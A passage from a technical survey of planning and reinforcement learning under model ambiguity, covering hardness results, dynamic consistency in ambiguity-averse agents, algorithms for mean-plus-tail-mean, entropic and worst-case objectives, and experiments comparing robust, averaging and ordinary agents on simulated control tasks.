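Separate proofs show that two of these problems are NP-hard, which doesn't follow from their lack of a Bellman equation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Benyamine and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Yann Le Tallec that averaging over a fixed unknown model is NP-hard even with two equally weighted models, and a 2010 proof by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that the percentile objective is NP-hard for general distributions.

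Lobo and colleagues' hardness result for mean plus tail mean follows from the one for averaging, which is a special case of their objective. It does not cover the settings a designer would actually use, and Benyamine and colleagues list objectives based on the tail mean among those of unknown difficulty. A short argument shows that optimizing the tail mean is at least as hard as averaging. Given any averaging problem, we can scale its weights down to a total of q and add one more model with weight 1 − q that sends the agent straight to a reward higher than it could earn under the others. The worst fraction q then consists of exactly the original models, so the best policy for the tail mean is the best policy for the original average. The same holds for any mixture with the mean. Benyamine and colleagues also describe the difficulty of the entropic value as unknown.

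A problem with a fixed unknown model is a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the model, which never changes. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that, for general POMDPs, deciding whether a history-dependent policy can reach a given value is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably many harder ones. The question is probably easier for policies that use only the time and the current observation, but *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports that it is still NP-complete in every subclass of POMDP except ordinary MDPs.

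Some questions are easier when the hidden part never changes, because the agent's uncertainty about the model can't grow on average. Bordais and Raskin use this to approximate, to any precision, the best average probability of achieving goals such as eventually reaching a given state. Most comparable questions about POMDPs are undecidable. They also prove that the best worst-case value over a finite list of models equals the best average value under the least favorable weights on those models. For the two doors, those weights are equal and the value is 0.95.

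### An agent that abandons its plan

Economists met the same obstacle in studying rational planning. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. It is consequentialist if its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024) points out that an agent with both properties can value its plans recursively and find the best one by dynamic programming.

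An urn with a second stage shows how ambiguity aversion breaks the connection. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all black or all yellow, with equal weight on each. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 100. If not, the agent hears "not yellow" and bets on red or black, again for 100. A smooth-ambiguity agent with θ = 0.02 updates its weights by Bayes's rule and values the two bets as follows:

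| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Value before the draw | Value after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 56.3 | 43.5 |
| Black | 66.7 | 40.2 |

Before the draw, betting on black is the better plan because it has no ambiguity. The agent wins if the ball is black or yellow, and 60 of the 90 balls are one or the other under both compositions. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, black becomes ambiguous. It now wins two-thirds of the time under one composition and never under the other, and the agent switches to red. An agent that foresaw the switch would pay up to 10.4 before the draw to remove its later choice. A worst-case agent reverses more sharply. It values black at 66.7 and red at 33.3 beforehand, then black at 0 and red at 33.3. An averaging agent is indifferent both times.

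The switch does no harm if a designer computes the whole policy in advance and the agent follows it. It matters for an agent that replans as data arrive, and for any algorithm that works backwards from the last decision, because the algorithm assumes that the agent will make whichever later choice looks best at that point.

### What consistency costs

In 2009 Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published a recursive version of smooth ambiguity. It applies φ at every step to the expected value of what follows, instead of once to the return of the whole plan:

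V(now) = reward + γ × φ⁻¹( Σ over models m of w(m) × φ( expected next V under m ) )

The agent updates w after each observation. It is automatically consistent because it values each plan using the same valuations that it will later use to choose. In the urn example, it chooses red from the start, at a value of 58.9, and does not switch.

But the recursive agent values the black plan at only 56.2, although that plan wins two-thirds of the time under either composition. The agent deducts once for not knowing how likely yellow is and again for not knowing how likely black is after that, even though the two uncertainties cancel exactly, so it can no longer recognise a hedge that works across two steps. The characterisation theorem doesn't apply to the recursive rule because the rule's valuation doesn't depend only on the distribution of returns. The black plan has the same return under every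 model as a sure payment of 66.7, but the agent values the two differently.

The strength of the caution also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If a process gains 1 per unit of time under one model and loses 1 under another, and the models keep equal weights throughout, caution lowers the agent's value by about θ/2 over a single step of length 1. Over ten steps of length 1/10, it lowers the value by only about θ/20 in total, because the variance between models shrinks with the square of the step length. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) proposes a way to rescale the aversion parameters so that their effect doesn't disappear as the step length goes to zero.

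The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a rectangular set of models restores consistency for the worst-case rule. In the urn, the chance of yellow is 0 or 2/3, and the chance that a ball which isn't yellow is red is 1/3 or 1. A rectangular set must contain every combination of these, so the agent has to consider an urn in which all 90 balls are red, even though it knows this is false. The worst case for the black plan then falls from 66.7 to 0, and the agent chooses red from the start. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the repair as adding experts to a panel, each with their own probabilities, until the panel forms the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one.

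An agent can instead keep its plan by changing how it updates. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) characterises the update rules that make smooth-ambiguity and variational preferences dynamically consistent. After hearing "not yellow", the smooth-ambiguity agent would stay with black if it put a weight above about 0.78 on the black composition, whereas Bayes's rule gives 0.75. If there were no prize for yellow, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and it would need a weight below 0.78 to keep that plan. Its beliefs after the same news therefore depend on a prize it can no longer win, so it gives up consequentialism and can't use the usual backward calculation.

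Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show how recursion limits an agent's attitude to ambiguity. They require the agent's valuation of the whole plan to agree with its valuation one step at a time, a condition they call generalised rectangularity. For ordinary expectations, this means that averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. They also assume monotonicity, so the agent never strictly prefers a plan that does no better than another in any possible run. Recursion and monotonicity together imply constant ambiguity aversion. The recursive smooth rule therefore satisfies monotonicity with exponential φ, but violates it in some problems with logarithmic φ. If the agent also likes hedging, its preferences must be variational, such as those given by a KL penalty at every step.

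These results allow many more rules than Benyamine and colleagues' theorem does, because Marinacci and colleagues don't require a plan's value to depend only on how its returns are distributed over models. A smooth-ambiguity agent that applies its rule once, to the whole plan, is more restricted. Savochkin and colleagues find that such an agent can be both consistent and consequentialist only if its beliefs meet a condition resembling rectangularity, and in fewer situations than they had hoped.

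### What the theorem leaves open

Benyamine and colleagues prove that an intermediate rule has no Bellman equation that uses only the original states and holds in every problem. The rule can still have one that holds in particular problems, for example when the agent makes a single uncertain move per run. The theorem does not limit the size of the error in other problems. In the process with Start and End, the Bellman step is wrong by 3% and planning in the averaged model is wrong by 4%. A designer might accept errors of that size.

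A designer can also enlarge the state, as an averaging agent does with its weights, or optimise the original objective directly by following its gradient. The theorem covers neither approach, and it doesn't apply to rules that consider a set of possible weights or to the average reward per step. Benyamine and colleagues also leave open the more basic question of whether having a Bellman equation is equivalent, in some sense, to having a stationary optimal policy. If it isn't, some intermediate rule might still have a stationary optimal policy, even though dynamic programming can't find it.

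## How intermediate objectives are optimised

Almost no intermediate rule has a Bellman equation on the original states, so designers have to compute policies another way. Benyamine and colleagues mention following the gradient of the objective, adding information to the state, or applying the caution separately at every step and accepting the objective that results. Exact search is also possible for small problems. Several published algorithms maximise a different objective from the one their designers started with, which can change what the agent does.

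### Exact search by integer programming

Lobo and colleagues have one method that leaves their criterion, mean plus tail mean with a fixed unknown model, almost intact. They draw a finite sample of models from the posterior and write the search for the best deterministic stationary policy as a mixed-integer linear program. The objective and constraints of such a program are linear, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are:

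- π(s, a), which is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise
- u(s, a, m), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s under model m, multiplied by the model's weight w(m)
- b, the cutoff in the tail-mean formula
- y(m), the shortfall of the return under m below the cutoff, also multiplied by w(m)

The program maximises

(1 − λ) × Σ u(s, a, m) × r(s, a, m) + λ × [ b − (1/q) × Σ y(m) ]

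where r(s, a, m) is the expected immediate reward under m. For each model, the visits to a state must match the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, so that u describes behaviour the model allows. Each y(m) must be at least w(m) × (b − return under m), and never negative.

The agent doesn't know which model is true, so it has to use one policy under all of them. The natural constraint says that u(s, a, m) equals π(s, a) times all the visits to s under m, but this multiplies two unknowns and isn't linear. Lobo and colleagues use

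u(s, a, m) ≤ π(s, a) × w(m)/(1 − γ)

instead. All the visits under a model add up to w(m)/(1 − γ), so the constraint has no effect when π is 1, and it forces u to zero when π is 0.

Software usually solves such programs by branching. It first lets π take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the best achievable value. It then fixes the π values at 0 or 1 one at a time and discards any branch whose bound falls below the value of the best policy found so far. These bounds can be loose. In the room with two doors, only one of which opens, if π is 0.5 for each door, the constraint lets the agent use the left door under one model and the right door under the other. The bound is therefore 1, the return of an agent that already knows which door opens, although no deterministic stationary policy averages more than 0.5.

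One of Lobo and colleagues' test problems has 51 states, 5 actions and 100 sampled models, which gives 25,500 visit variables, 255 whole-number variables and about 4 × 10³⁵ possible policies. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. The sample also limits accuracy in the tail. With 100 equally weighted models and q = 0.05, the tail mean depends on only five of them, so a policy can look good because it happens to suit those five.

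Another drawback is that the program considers only deterministic policies. In the room with two doors, it can't find the policy of tossing a coin at every step, which returns 0.909 whichever door opens. Lobo and colleagues argue that designers often want deterministic policies. Doctors may find it unethical to randomise treatment outside a trial, and a random policy is harder to reproduce and diagnose.

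### Letting the adversary choose again in each state

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues approximate their criterion by a rectangular robust MDP. They start from its equivalent form as a limited worst case, in which an adversary picks new weights ξ within fixed limits and the agent receives the mean return under ξ. They then make two changes:

1. They move the average inside the return. The agent no longer averages a policy's returns under the separate models, but computes its return in a single model whose transition probabilities are the ξ-weighted means.
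2. They let the adversary pick a different ξ in every state.

The first change can raise or lower the value, as planning in an averaged model always can. The second can lower it but never raise it, because an adversary that chooses weights separately in each state can still choose the same weights everywhere if that lowers the value most.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a bridge and then a tunnel. In one of two equally weighted models the bridge is slow, and in the other the tunnel is. A slow crossing has a reward of −10, a fast one has a reward of 0, and discounting is negligible. The route then returns −10 under both models, so its mean and tail mean are both −10 for any q. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the adversary can raise a model's weight from 0.5 to at most 0.75. At the bridge, it gives 0.75 to the model with the slow bridge, which makes the expected reward −7.5. At the tunnel,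 it gives 0.75 to the other model, which adds another −7.5. The route's value is therefore −15, so the robot would choose a detour with a certain return of −14 instead. The first change does no harm here, so all the extra pessimism comes from the second.

In exchange, the agent gets a Bellman equation. At each state it chooses action probabilities d(a), a cutoff b and shortfalls y(m) to maximise

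(1 − λ) × Σ w(m) x(m) + λ × [ b − (1/q) × Σ w(m) y(m) ]

where x(m) is the expected immediate reward plus discounted next value under model m, given the action probabilities, and each y(m) must be at least b − x(m) and at least 0. So the agent applies mean plus tail mean to the outcome of a single step. This is a linear program with one variable per action, one per model and one for the cutoff, which a computer solves quickly. Repeating it across the states converges as ordinary value iteration does.

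When there are too many states to list, Lobo and colleagues approximate the value function by a weighted sum of state features. Their algorithm, soft-robust value iteration, simulates the current policy in the averaged model, solves the linear program at the states the policy visits, and refits the feature weights by least squares. It repeats these steps until the values barely change.

A faster version also lets the adversary choose separately for each action. The agent can then score each action independently by sorting the models, in time that grows only slightly faster than their number, and never needs to randomise. But it can no longer hedge within a state. In the room with two doors, with λ = 1 and q = 0.5, tossing a coin is still worth 0.909 under the linear program. In the faster version, the adversary makes whichever door the agent tries stick, so the room is worth 0 and the agent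 would prefer any certain reward, however small, to trying a door.

Lobo and colleagues bound how much the approximation can lose. If the agent uses the approximate problem's best policy, its value under the original criterion falls short of the best possible by at most

(2γ × ε₁ × r_max + ε₂)/(1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. ε₁ comes from the first change and measures how much the models disagree about where the agent spends its time. It is the difference between two models in the expected discounted visits to each state, summed over states and maximised over all pairs of models and all policies. ε₂ comes from the second change.

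ε₂ vanishes if the same ranking of the models from best to worst holds at every state and for every action. The adversary then wants the same weights everywhere and gains nothing from choosing again. This would be the case for the robot if the models disagreed about a storm that slows both the bridge and the tunnel.

ε₁ is less helpful. If a policy visits every state equally often under all the models, and rewards depend only on the state and action, then its return is the same under all the models. In such problems the bound guarantees that the first change is harmless only when there is no ambiguity left to be averse to. The bound is also loose. In the earlier two-state chain, where the probability of leaving the rewarding state is 0.1 or 0.9, moving the average inside the return changes the value by 0.82, while the bound for this change alone allows 82.

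The result isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the original criterion either. At λ = 0 the adversary cannot change the averaged model, so the method plans in that model, which can overestimate a policy's return.

### Giving the adversary a budget

One way to reduce the extra pessimism is to let the adversary depart from a nominal model at most k times in a run. If the nominal model makes both crossings fast and k is 1, the robot's worst case returns to −10. With k = 0 the agent plans for the nominal model alone, and with unlimited k it plans for the full rectangular worst case. Changing k is therefore another way to adjust the agent's pessimism, although this method doesn't use the models' weights.

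Grand-Clément describes how to solve this problem by adding the number of departures so far to the state. At each step the adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities or departs from them, which adds one to the count, and an ordinary robust Bellman equation holds on the enlarged state. The number of states grows only by a factor of k + 1, and the best policy needs no other memory.

A more general version works for finite-horizon problems in which the transition probabilities already revealed leave only a few possible sets for those still to come. The enlarged state records which set applies. The agent must observe the transition probabilities after each step, not only the next state. A robot that crosses a bridge slowly once, for example, may not be able to tell whether the bridge is usually slow or the crossing was unlucky. For some model sets, the state must also distinguish so many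 possibilities that the enlarged problem is too big to solve.

### Re-solving as beliefs change

Another group of methods defines the objective by its Bellman equation. For each action in a state, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the expected reward plus discounted next value under each model, then applies a risk measure to these numbers across the current posterior. The state's value is the result for the best action. If the risk measure is mean plus tail mean, this is the same equation as Lobo and colleagues' less computationally demanding version, so it is equally pessimistic. Benyamine and colleagues note that such nested objectives are harder to interpret because they don't correspond to any simple statement about the distribution of returns.

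Over many steps, the equation describes an agent that faces a new model drawn from the posterior at each step. However, the agent keeps collecting data and solves the problem again with an updated posterior. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) does this with a quantile of the posterior as the risk measure, so the value function and the best policy change as evidence arrives. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alternates between updating the posterior and improving a two-layer risk objective. In the long run, its posterior converges to the true transition probabilities of the training environment, where its policy becomes nearly optimal.

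Each round of planning treats the current posterior as permanent, so the agent doesn't account for what it will learn. This happens in the room with two doors even when the agent isn't cautious. An agent that uses the plain mean expects a 50% chance of leaving at every attempt and values the room at 0.909. But after one failure its posterior rules out the door it tried, so it switches doors and earns 0.95 on average. Because its plans leave out the benefit of learning, the agent would also decline an informative test that required giving up some reward.

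When the model set is finite, an agent that tracks its weights can in principle solve the original problem exactly. Mean plus tail mean and smooth ambiguity with exponential φ are both minima over alternative weights, and if policies can use memory and randomise, maximising over policies and minimising over weights can be done in either order. The agent can therefore search for the weights that minimise the best achievable average return plus any penalty. But testing each candidate set of weights means solving an averaging problem, which is already hard. The minimising weights also do not determine which policy to use. In the earlier urn with a second stage, the minimising weights at θ = 0.02 are the original equal ones. An averaging agent with these weights is indifferent between red and black, but only black gives the smooth-ambiguity agent the full value of 66.7.

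### Aversion that varies over time

Hau and colleagues get an exact Bellman equation for an entropic rule by applying the rule to both chance and model uncertainty. They argue that being averse to one but neutral to the other can describe people's preferences poorly and may make the computation needlessly hard.

Write E_θ[X] for the entropic value of a random amount X, which is −(1/θ) times the log of the mean of exp(−θX). The derivation needs two properties. The first is that an agent can compute the entropic value in stages:

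E_θ[X] = E_θ[ E_θ[X | Y] ]

This holds because exp(−θ × E_θ[X | Y]) is the mean of exp(−θX) given Y, and averaging these means over Y gives the overall mean. The second is the rescaling rule noted earlier. For any positive constant c,

E_θ[cX] = c × E_cθ[X]

Now let G be the discounted return from the next step onwards, and let the aversion at step t be θγ^t. The return from step t is r + γG. Splitting it by the next state s′ gives

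E_θγ^t[r + γG] = E_θγ^t[ r + E_θγ^t[γG | s′] ] = E_θγ^t[ r + γ × E_θγ^(t+1)[G | s′] ]

The inner term is the value of the next state at step t + 1, with the aversion that belongs to that step. Writing out the entropic value gives the Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/(θγ^t)) × log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θγ^(t+1) V_(t+1)(s′)) ]

Here P is the averaged model. Some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the time. It may have to depend on the time even when the horizon is infinite, because the aversion decreases with each step.

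The averaged model appears because Hau and colleagues assume redrawn models. At each step the agent needs the mean of exp(−θγ^(t+1) V) over both the model and the next state. For model weights w(m) and transition probabilities P_m(s′), that mean is

Σ over m of w(m) × Σ over s′ of P_m(s′) × exp(−θγ^(t+1) V(s′))

Swapping the two sums combines the models' probabilities into Σ w(m) P_m(s′), the averaged model's probability of s′. The result depends on the models only through this average, so the method solves risk-averse planning in the averaged model exactly and has no aversion specific to ambiguity.

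When the model is fixed but unknown, the derivation still works if the state includes the agent's current weights. The cancellation then applies to whole runs, as in Hashidate's theorem, so it still removes the distinction between ambiguity and chance.

An endless problem has no last step from which to work backwards. Truncating the problem at step T and acting arbitrarily afterwards loses an amount proportional to γ^T. Hau and colleagues instead solve the ordinary risk-neutral problem first, use its value function as the value at step T, and follow its policy from then on. This works well because the aversion is already small by that time. With rewards in a range of width R, the loss is at most

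θ × R² × γ^(2T) / (8 × (1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.9, θ = 1 and R = 1, working back from T = 34 is enough to come within 0.01 of the best value. The calculation takes about as long as ordinary planning.

The meaning of θ depends on the scale of the rewards, so Hau and colleagues prefer the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). For a fraction q it is

max over θ of [ E_θ[return] − log(1/q)/θ ]

This is the formula for a hard limit of log(1/q) on KL divergence, so EVaR is the lowest expected return over all distributions of returns within that divergence of the averaged model's. Doubling every reward doubles EVaR, and q has a similar role to the q in a tail mean. But EVaR is never higher than the tail mean and can be much lower. In the running example, if the chance of losing 50 is known to be 0.1 and q = 0.5, acting has a tail mean of −2 and an EVaR of about −24.6.

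EVaR can't be computed in stages, but for any given θ the problem reduces to the entropic one. The agent solves it for a grid of θ values, because the score can have several peaks as θ varies, and keeps the policy that scores highest. Hau and colleagues show how to space the values so that the loss is at most a chosen δ. For q = 0.01, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, about 76 values suffice. When models are redrawn, EVaR also depends only on the averaged model, so switching to it doesn't restore the distinction between ambiguity and chance.

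### Following the gradient

A gradient method needs no Bellman equation for the objective, only an estimate of how the objective changes as the policy's parameters change. Derman and colleagues use an actor-critic algorithm. The critic is a running estimate of the value function, and the actor is the policy. After the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm computes

δ = reward − average reward so far + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

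where P is the averaged model. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the critic expected, so the algorithm raises V(s) and makes the action more likely. A standard actor-critic uses the value of the one next state it observes. Derman and colleagues average over all possible next states, so the designer has to supply the averaged model explicitly.

Each update takes little computation, and the algorithm can learn while it acts. Derman and colleagues prove that it converges to a local optimum of the average reward in the averaged model, apart from an error due to the approximate critic. However, the gradient formula requires states to be sampled in the proportions the averaged model would produce, while the algorithm generates its runs with a nominal model, which can produce considerably different proportions.

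Eriksson and Dimitrakakis take the gradient of the entropic value across fixed models, which is smooth ambiguity with exponential φ. If J(m) is the policy's return under model m, the gradient is

Σ w(m) exp(−θJ(m)) × ∇J(m) / Σ w(m) exp(−θJ(m))

With a KL-penalised adversary, the gradient of the objective is a weighted mean of the ordinary policy gradients under the separate models. The weights are those the adversary would choose for the current policy, so they change as the policy changes.

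Suppose the agent in the running example acts with probability x, so that its return is 10x under the good models, which have weight 0.9, and −50x under the bad one. At x = 1 and θ = 0.02, the bad model's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.27. The gradient is 10 × 0.73 − 50 × 0.27, or about −6.2, so the agent should act less often. At x = 0 the weights are unchanged, and the gradient is +4. The gradient is zero at x = 0.49, where the bad model's weight is 1/6. This mixed policy has an objective value of +1.05, compared with −0.43 for always acting and 0 for doing nothing. A gradient method finds it without special provision.

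Real problems require estimates of J(m) and its gradient from simulated runs. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use one set of runs for the exponential in the numerator, another under the same model for the gradient, and a third under a separately drawn model for the denominator. If the exponential and the gradient shared the same runs, their errors would be correlated, and the average of their product would be wrong. Because the denominator is estimated independently of the numerator, its error scales the step without changing the step's average direction. The average size of the step is still slightly off, since the average of 1/x isn't 1 divided by the average of x.

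Noise in the estimated returns also biases the exponential upward. Consider a bet with a known 50% chance of paying 100. Its expected payoff is 50, so at θ = 0.02 the exponential should be exp(−1), or 0.368. An estimate from a single run averages 0.568, and one based on the mean of ten runs averages 0.387. Models with noisy returns therefore get too much weight, which brings back some aversion to known randomness. Using more runs per model reduces the bias but slows every update. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis name speed and high variance as the main obstacles to using their algorithm on harder problems, since it needs many sampled models and each takes a lot of computation to draw.

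They also propose an approximate form of backward induction for small problems. The algorithm stores a separate value function for each model. In every state it picks the action with the best smooth-ambiguity value, then updates each model's value function for that choice. This avoids using the averaged model, but it applies the original weights in every state, ignoring what the agent would have learned by getting there. It also considers only outcomes after the current state, so it can miss a hedge against earlier events.

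This method can fail in the urn with a second stage. Suppose the two compositions have equal weights after "not yellow". A bet on red then pays 33.3 on average under one composition and 100 under the other, for a value of 56.3. A bet on black pays 66.7 on average under the first and 0 under the second, for a value of 23.0. The algorithm therefore bets on red, and its plan is worth 56.3, although the plan to bet on black is worth 66.7. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say that the method has no guarantee unless the belief has concentrated on one model.

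Later work has stronger guarantees. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, derive a gradient for a broad class of coherent risk measures over a posterior with a fixed unknown model. Coherent measures are those that, among other conditions, double when every outcome doubles. The class includes mean plus tail mean but excludes the entropic value. For the tail mean, the method works as follows:

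1. Draw a sample of models from the posterior.
2. Estimate the current policy's return under each.
3. Keep the worst fraction q.
4. Average the policy gradients under those models and take a step in that direction.

Other coherent measures require solving a small optimisation problem to find the models' weights. The method also covers goals that aren't sums of rewards, such as matching how often an expert visits each state.

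This method optimises the original criterion directly, without an averaged model or an adversary that chooses again in each state. However, it is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero and small changes to the policy no longer help. To bring the gradient below ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps with 1/ε² sampled models each, so halving ε multiplies the total number of sampled models by 16. Wang and colleagues prove convergence to a globally best policy when the agent keeps collecting data, under further conditions on how policies relate to the states they visit. But their proof relies on the posterior converging to the true model, which eliminates the ambiguity.

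Benyamine and colleagues raise a further difficulty for gradient methods in general, which is that the best policy may need memory. A method that adjusts a stationary policy can't find a policy that uses memory, however well the optimisation goes.

### Breaking ties among worst-case policies

The worst-case rule still has a Bellman equation in rectangular problems, and several policies often share the highest guarantee. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) choose among these policies to improve the agent's returns under less adverse models without lowering the guarantee.

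One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty is independent across states, some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

In one example, an agent wants to reach a rewarding state. The first action gets it there with probability p and the second with probability 2p, where p is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case p is 0 and every policy returns 0, so a standard robust planner ranks the two actions equally, although the second is better for every other p. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.25, always taking the second action returns 4.5 and always taking the first returns 2.9.

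To find a best-effort policy, the algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps every policy with the highest guaranteed return. From these, it selects the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several still tie, it compares how fast their values rise as the transition probabilities move from the worst case towards the best, and keeps those with the fastest rise. It breaks any remaining tie by choosing the policy whose value is changing most slowly at the best case. The second round of value iteration less than doubles the computation, and comparing the slopes requires solving a set of linear equations for each state and action.

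The method doesn't use the models' weights, so an improbable model can decide a tie. Suppose one policy returns 0 under the worst model and 1 under all the others, while another returns 10 under a single improbable model and 0 under the rest. Neither dominates the other, and the algorithm picks the second because its best case is higher. A designer who has weights could instead break the tie by mean return. If every model has positive weight, the chosen policy is also best-effort, but finding it is hard again because it requires averaging over a fixed unknown model.

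Tie-breaking also has no effect when only one policy has the highest guarantee. This is the case in the running example, so a best-effort agent still does nothing there.

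## What agents trained on these objectives do

Most algorithms only approximate the objective their designers chose, so an agent's behaviour depends on its training as well as on that objective. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use small simulated problems, so they provide evidence about the objectives but not about what current systems can do.

### Control tasks in a changed environment

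In the control experiments, "soft-robust" means averaging over models, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the term for a penalised worst case. Researchers train an ordinary agent on one nominal model, an averaging agent on a weighted mixture of models, and a worst-case agent on the least favourable model at each step. They then change the environment and compare the agents' returns.

In 2018, Derman and colleagues compared ordinary, worst-case and averaging agents on the startup problem, where an agent chooses between founding a startup, teaching and an intermediate option. After 3,000 training episodes, they varied the chance of success and ran 600 test episodes at each value. The ordinary agent did best when success was likely, but worse than both other agents when it was unlikely. The worst-case agent's returns hardly varied but were lower than the averaging agent's.

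The gap between the worst-case and averaging agents may come from the training algorithm rather than their objectives. At the lowest chance of success in the model set, 0.1, teaching is worth 200 and the intermediate option is worth 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 410. An exact worst-case planner would therefore choose the intermediate option, as an averaging planner does with the weights described earlier. If the trained worst-case agent earned less than that option yields, its algorithm failed to find the best policy under the worst-case objective.

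The second task was Cart-Pole, in which the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. The model set contained five pole lengths, drawn at random around a nominal length of 0.3. The ordinary agent did well near the nominal length and badly at extreme lengths, while the worst-case agent's returns were steady throughout. The averaging agent beat the worst-case agent near the nominal length and the ordinary agent on longer poles, and its level of caution depended on the averaging weights.

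Derman and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents had to swing a pendulum upright and its mass changed. The ordinary agent's score dropped suddenly, below even the worst-case agent's, and the averaging agent was a compromise between the two. But returns varied so much between episodes that they scored each agent by its best 200-episode average, out of 800 test episodes per setting. This score can leave out three quarters of the episodes, including the failures that a cautious agent is supposed to prevent.

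In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues ran a larger comparison on nine simulated control tasks and got a different ranking. They used 30,000 training episodes and repeated each experiment five times. All the agents acted in a nominal simulator, but the cautious ones also used next states from three altered versions when they updated their value estimates. The tests used three further versions that no agent had trained on. In a balancing task, for example, these versions had poles of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres.

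The worst-case agent beat the ordinary agent in all nine tasks. The averaging agent beat the ordinary agent in eight, all except a running task with a simulated cheetah, but did not outperform the worst-case agent. In a walking task, the ordinary agent learned a regular gait, while the worst-case agent learned to drag one leg. Training for the worst case can therefore change how an agent does a task, rather than only making it more careful.

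The worst-case agent also did well on a much harder problem, in which a simulated robotic hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The hand's state has 79 numbers and each action has 20. The model set contained three cubes of different sizes. The worst-case agent's advantage over the ordinary agent was largest on the smallest test cubes. Mankowitz and colleagues did not report results for an averaging agent on this task.

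### Why the worst-case agents won

The test environments favoured the worst-case rule. In the main experiments, the nominal model was always at the low end of the model set, and the agents were tested on increasingly large changes. For the pendulum, the set contained lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 metres, and the test lengths were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres. If longer pendulums are harder to control, a worst-case agent trains mainly for 1.4 metres, the length closest to the tests. An averaging agent gives that length a weight of one third, and an ordinary agent gives it none.

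Checks by Mankowitz and colleagues support this explanation. When they replaced the 1.4-metre pendulum with one of 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0 metres, the agent performed better the closer the replacement was to the test lengths. When they moved the nominal model to the middle or top of the set, the ordinary agent improved as its training model came closer to the tests, but the worst-case agent still did at least as well.

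On a wider range of tests, starting at the nominal model, the averaging agent beat the worst-case agent when changes to the environment were small but fell behind as they grew. This agrees with the results of Derman and colleagues, and with those of Tang and colleagues for KL-penalised agents. Which agent does better therefore depends largely on how far the test environments differ from the nominal model. In Mankowitz and colleagues' two examples, both cautious agents were competitive with the ordinary one even in the nominal environment.

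Each update of the cautious agents used next states from three simulators, so their advantage might have come from having more data. To test this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes. Its test performance didn't improve, and in some cases it fell, which they attribute to overfitting the nominal simulator.

They also tried domain randomisation, a common method that trains an ordinary agent on many altered simulators. With the same three alterations, this agent did significantly worse than the worst-case agent on both tasks they examined. It improved with 100 alterations of the pendulum but still did not outperform the worst-case agent.

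It is less clear why domain randomisation should differ from the averaging agent. Mankowitz and colleagues note that domain randomisation averages the prediction errors from separate simulators, while their averaging agent first averages the values of the next states and then computes a single error. But for the squared error they use, both calculations give the same average update at any given state and action. If the agent predicts a value of 5 and three simulators give targets of 2, 4 and 9, the errors are −3, −1 and +4, which average zero. The averaged target is 5, so its error is also zero. Any difference more likely comes from the states the agents visit, because domain randomisation runs whole episodes in each altered simulator, whereas the averaging agent acts only in the nominal one.

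Designers usually choose such model sets by hand. To test whether models fitted to data could be used instead, Mankowitz and colleagues generated records for several pole lengths and pendulum masses, then fitted a transition model to each. With few records, the models were inaccurate and the agents performed poorly. With more records, worst-case agents trained on the fitted models began to outperform those trained on the true simulators, especially under large changes. With up to a million records, the two groups performed alike. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong models helped because their errors added small variations around each next state, giving the agent more adverse cases to train on.

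### Training on the tail mean

An agent trained on a tail mean should fall between the averaging and worst-case agents. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) tested this on three simulated robots: a two-legged "cheetah", a walker, and a hopper that has to get past a block of ice. Properties such as torso mass and ground friction varied at random, with one continuous and one discrete distribution for each robot, which made six environments.

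In one study, researchers trained an agent to maximise its average return while keeping its mean return over the worst tenth of runs above a set minimum. They compared it with an averaging agent, a worst-case agent and an agent that maximised only the mean of the worst tenth. For each environment, they set the minimum to the highest worst-tenth mean that any of these three agents had reached. They averaged each score over 36 repetitions of training.

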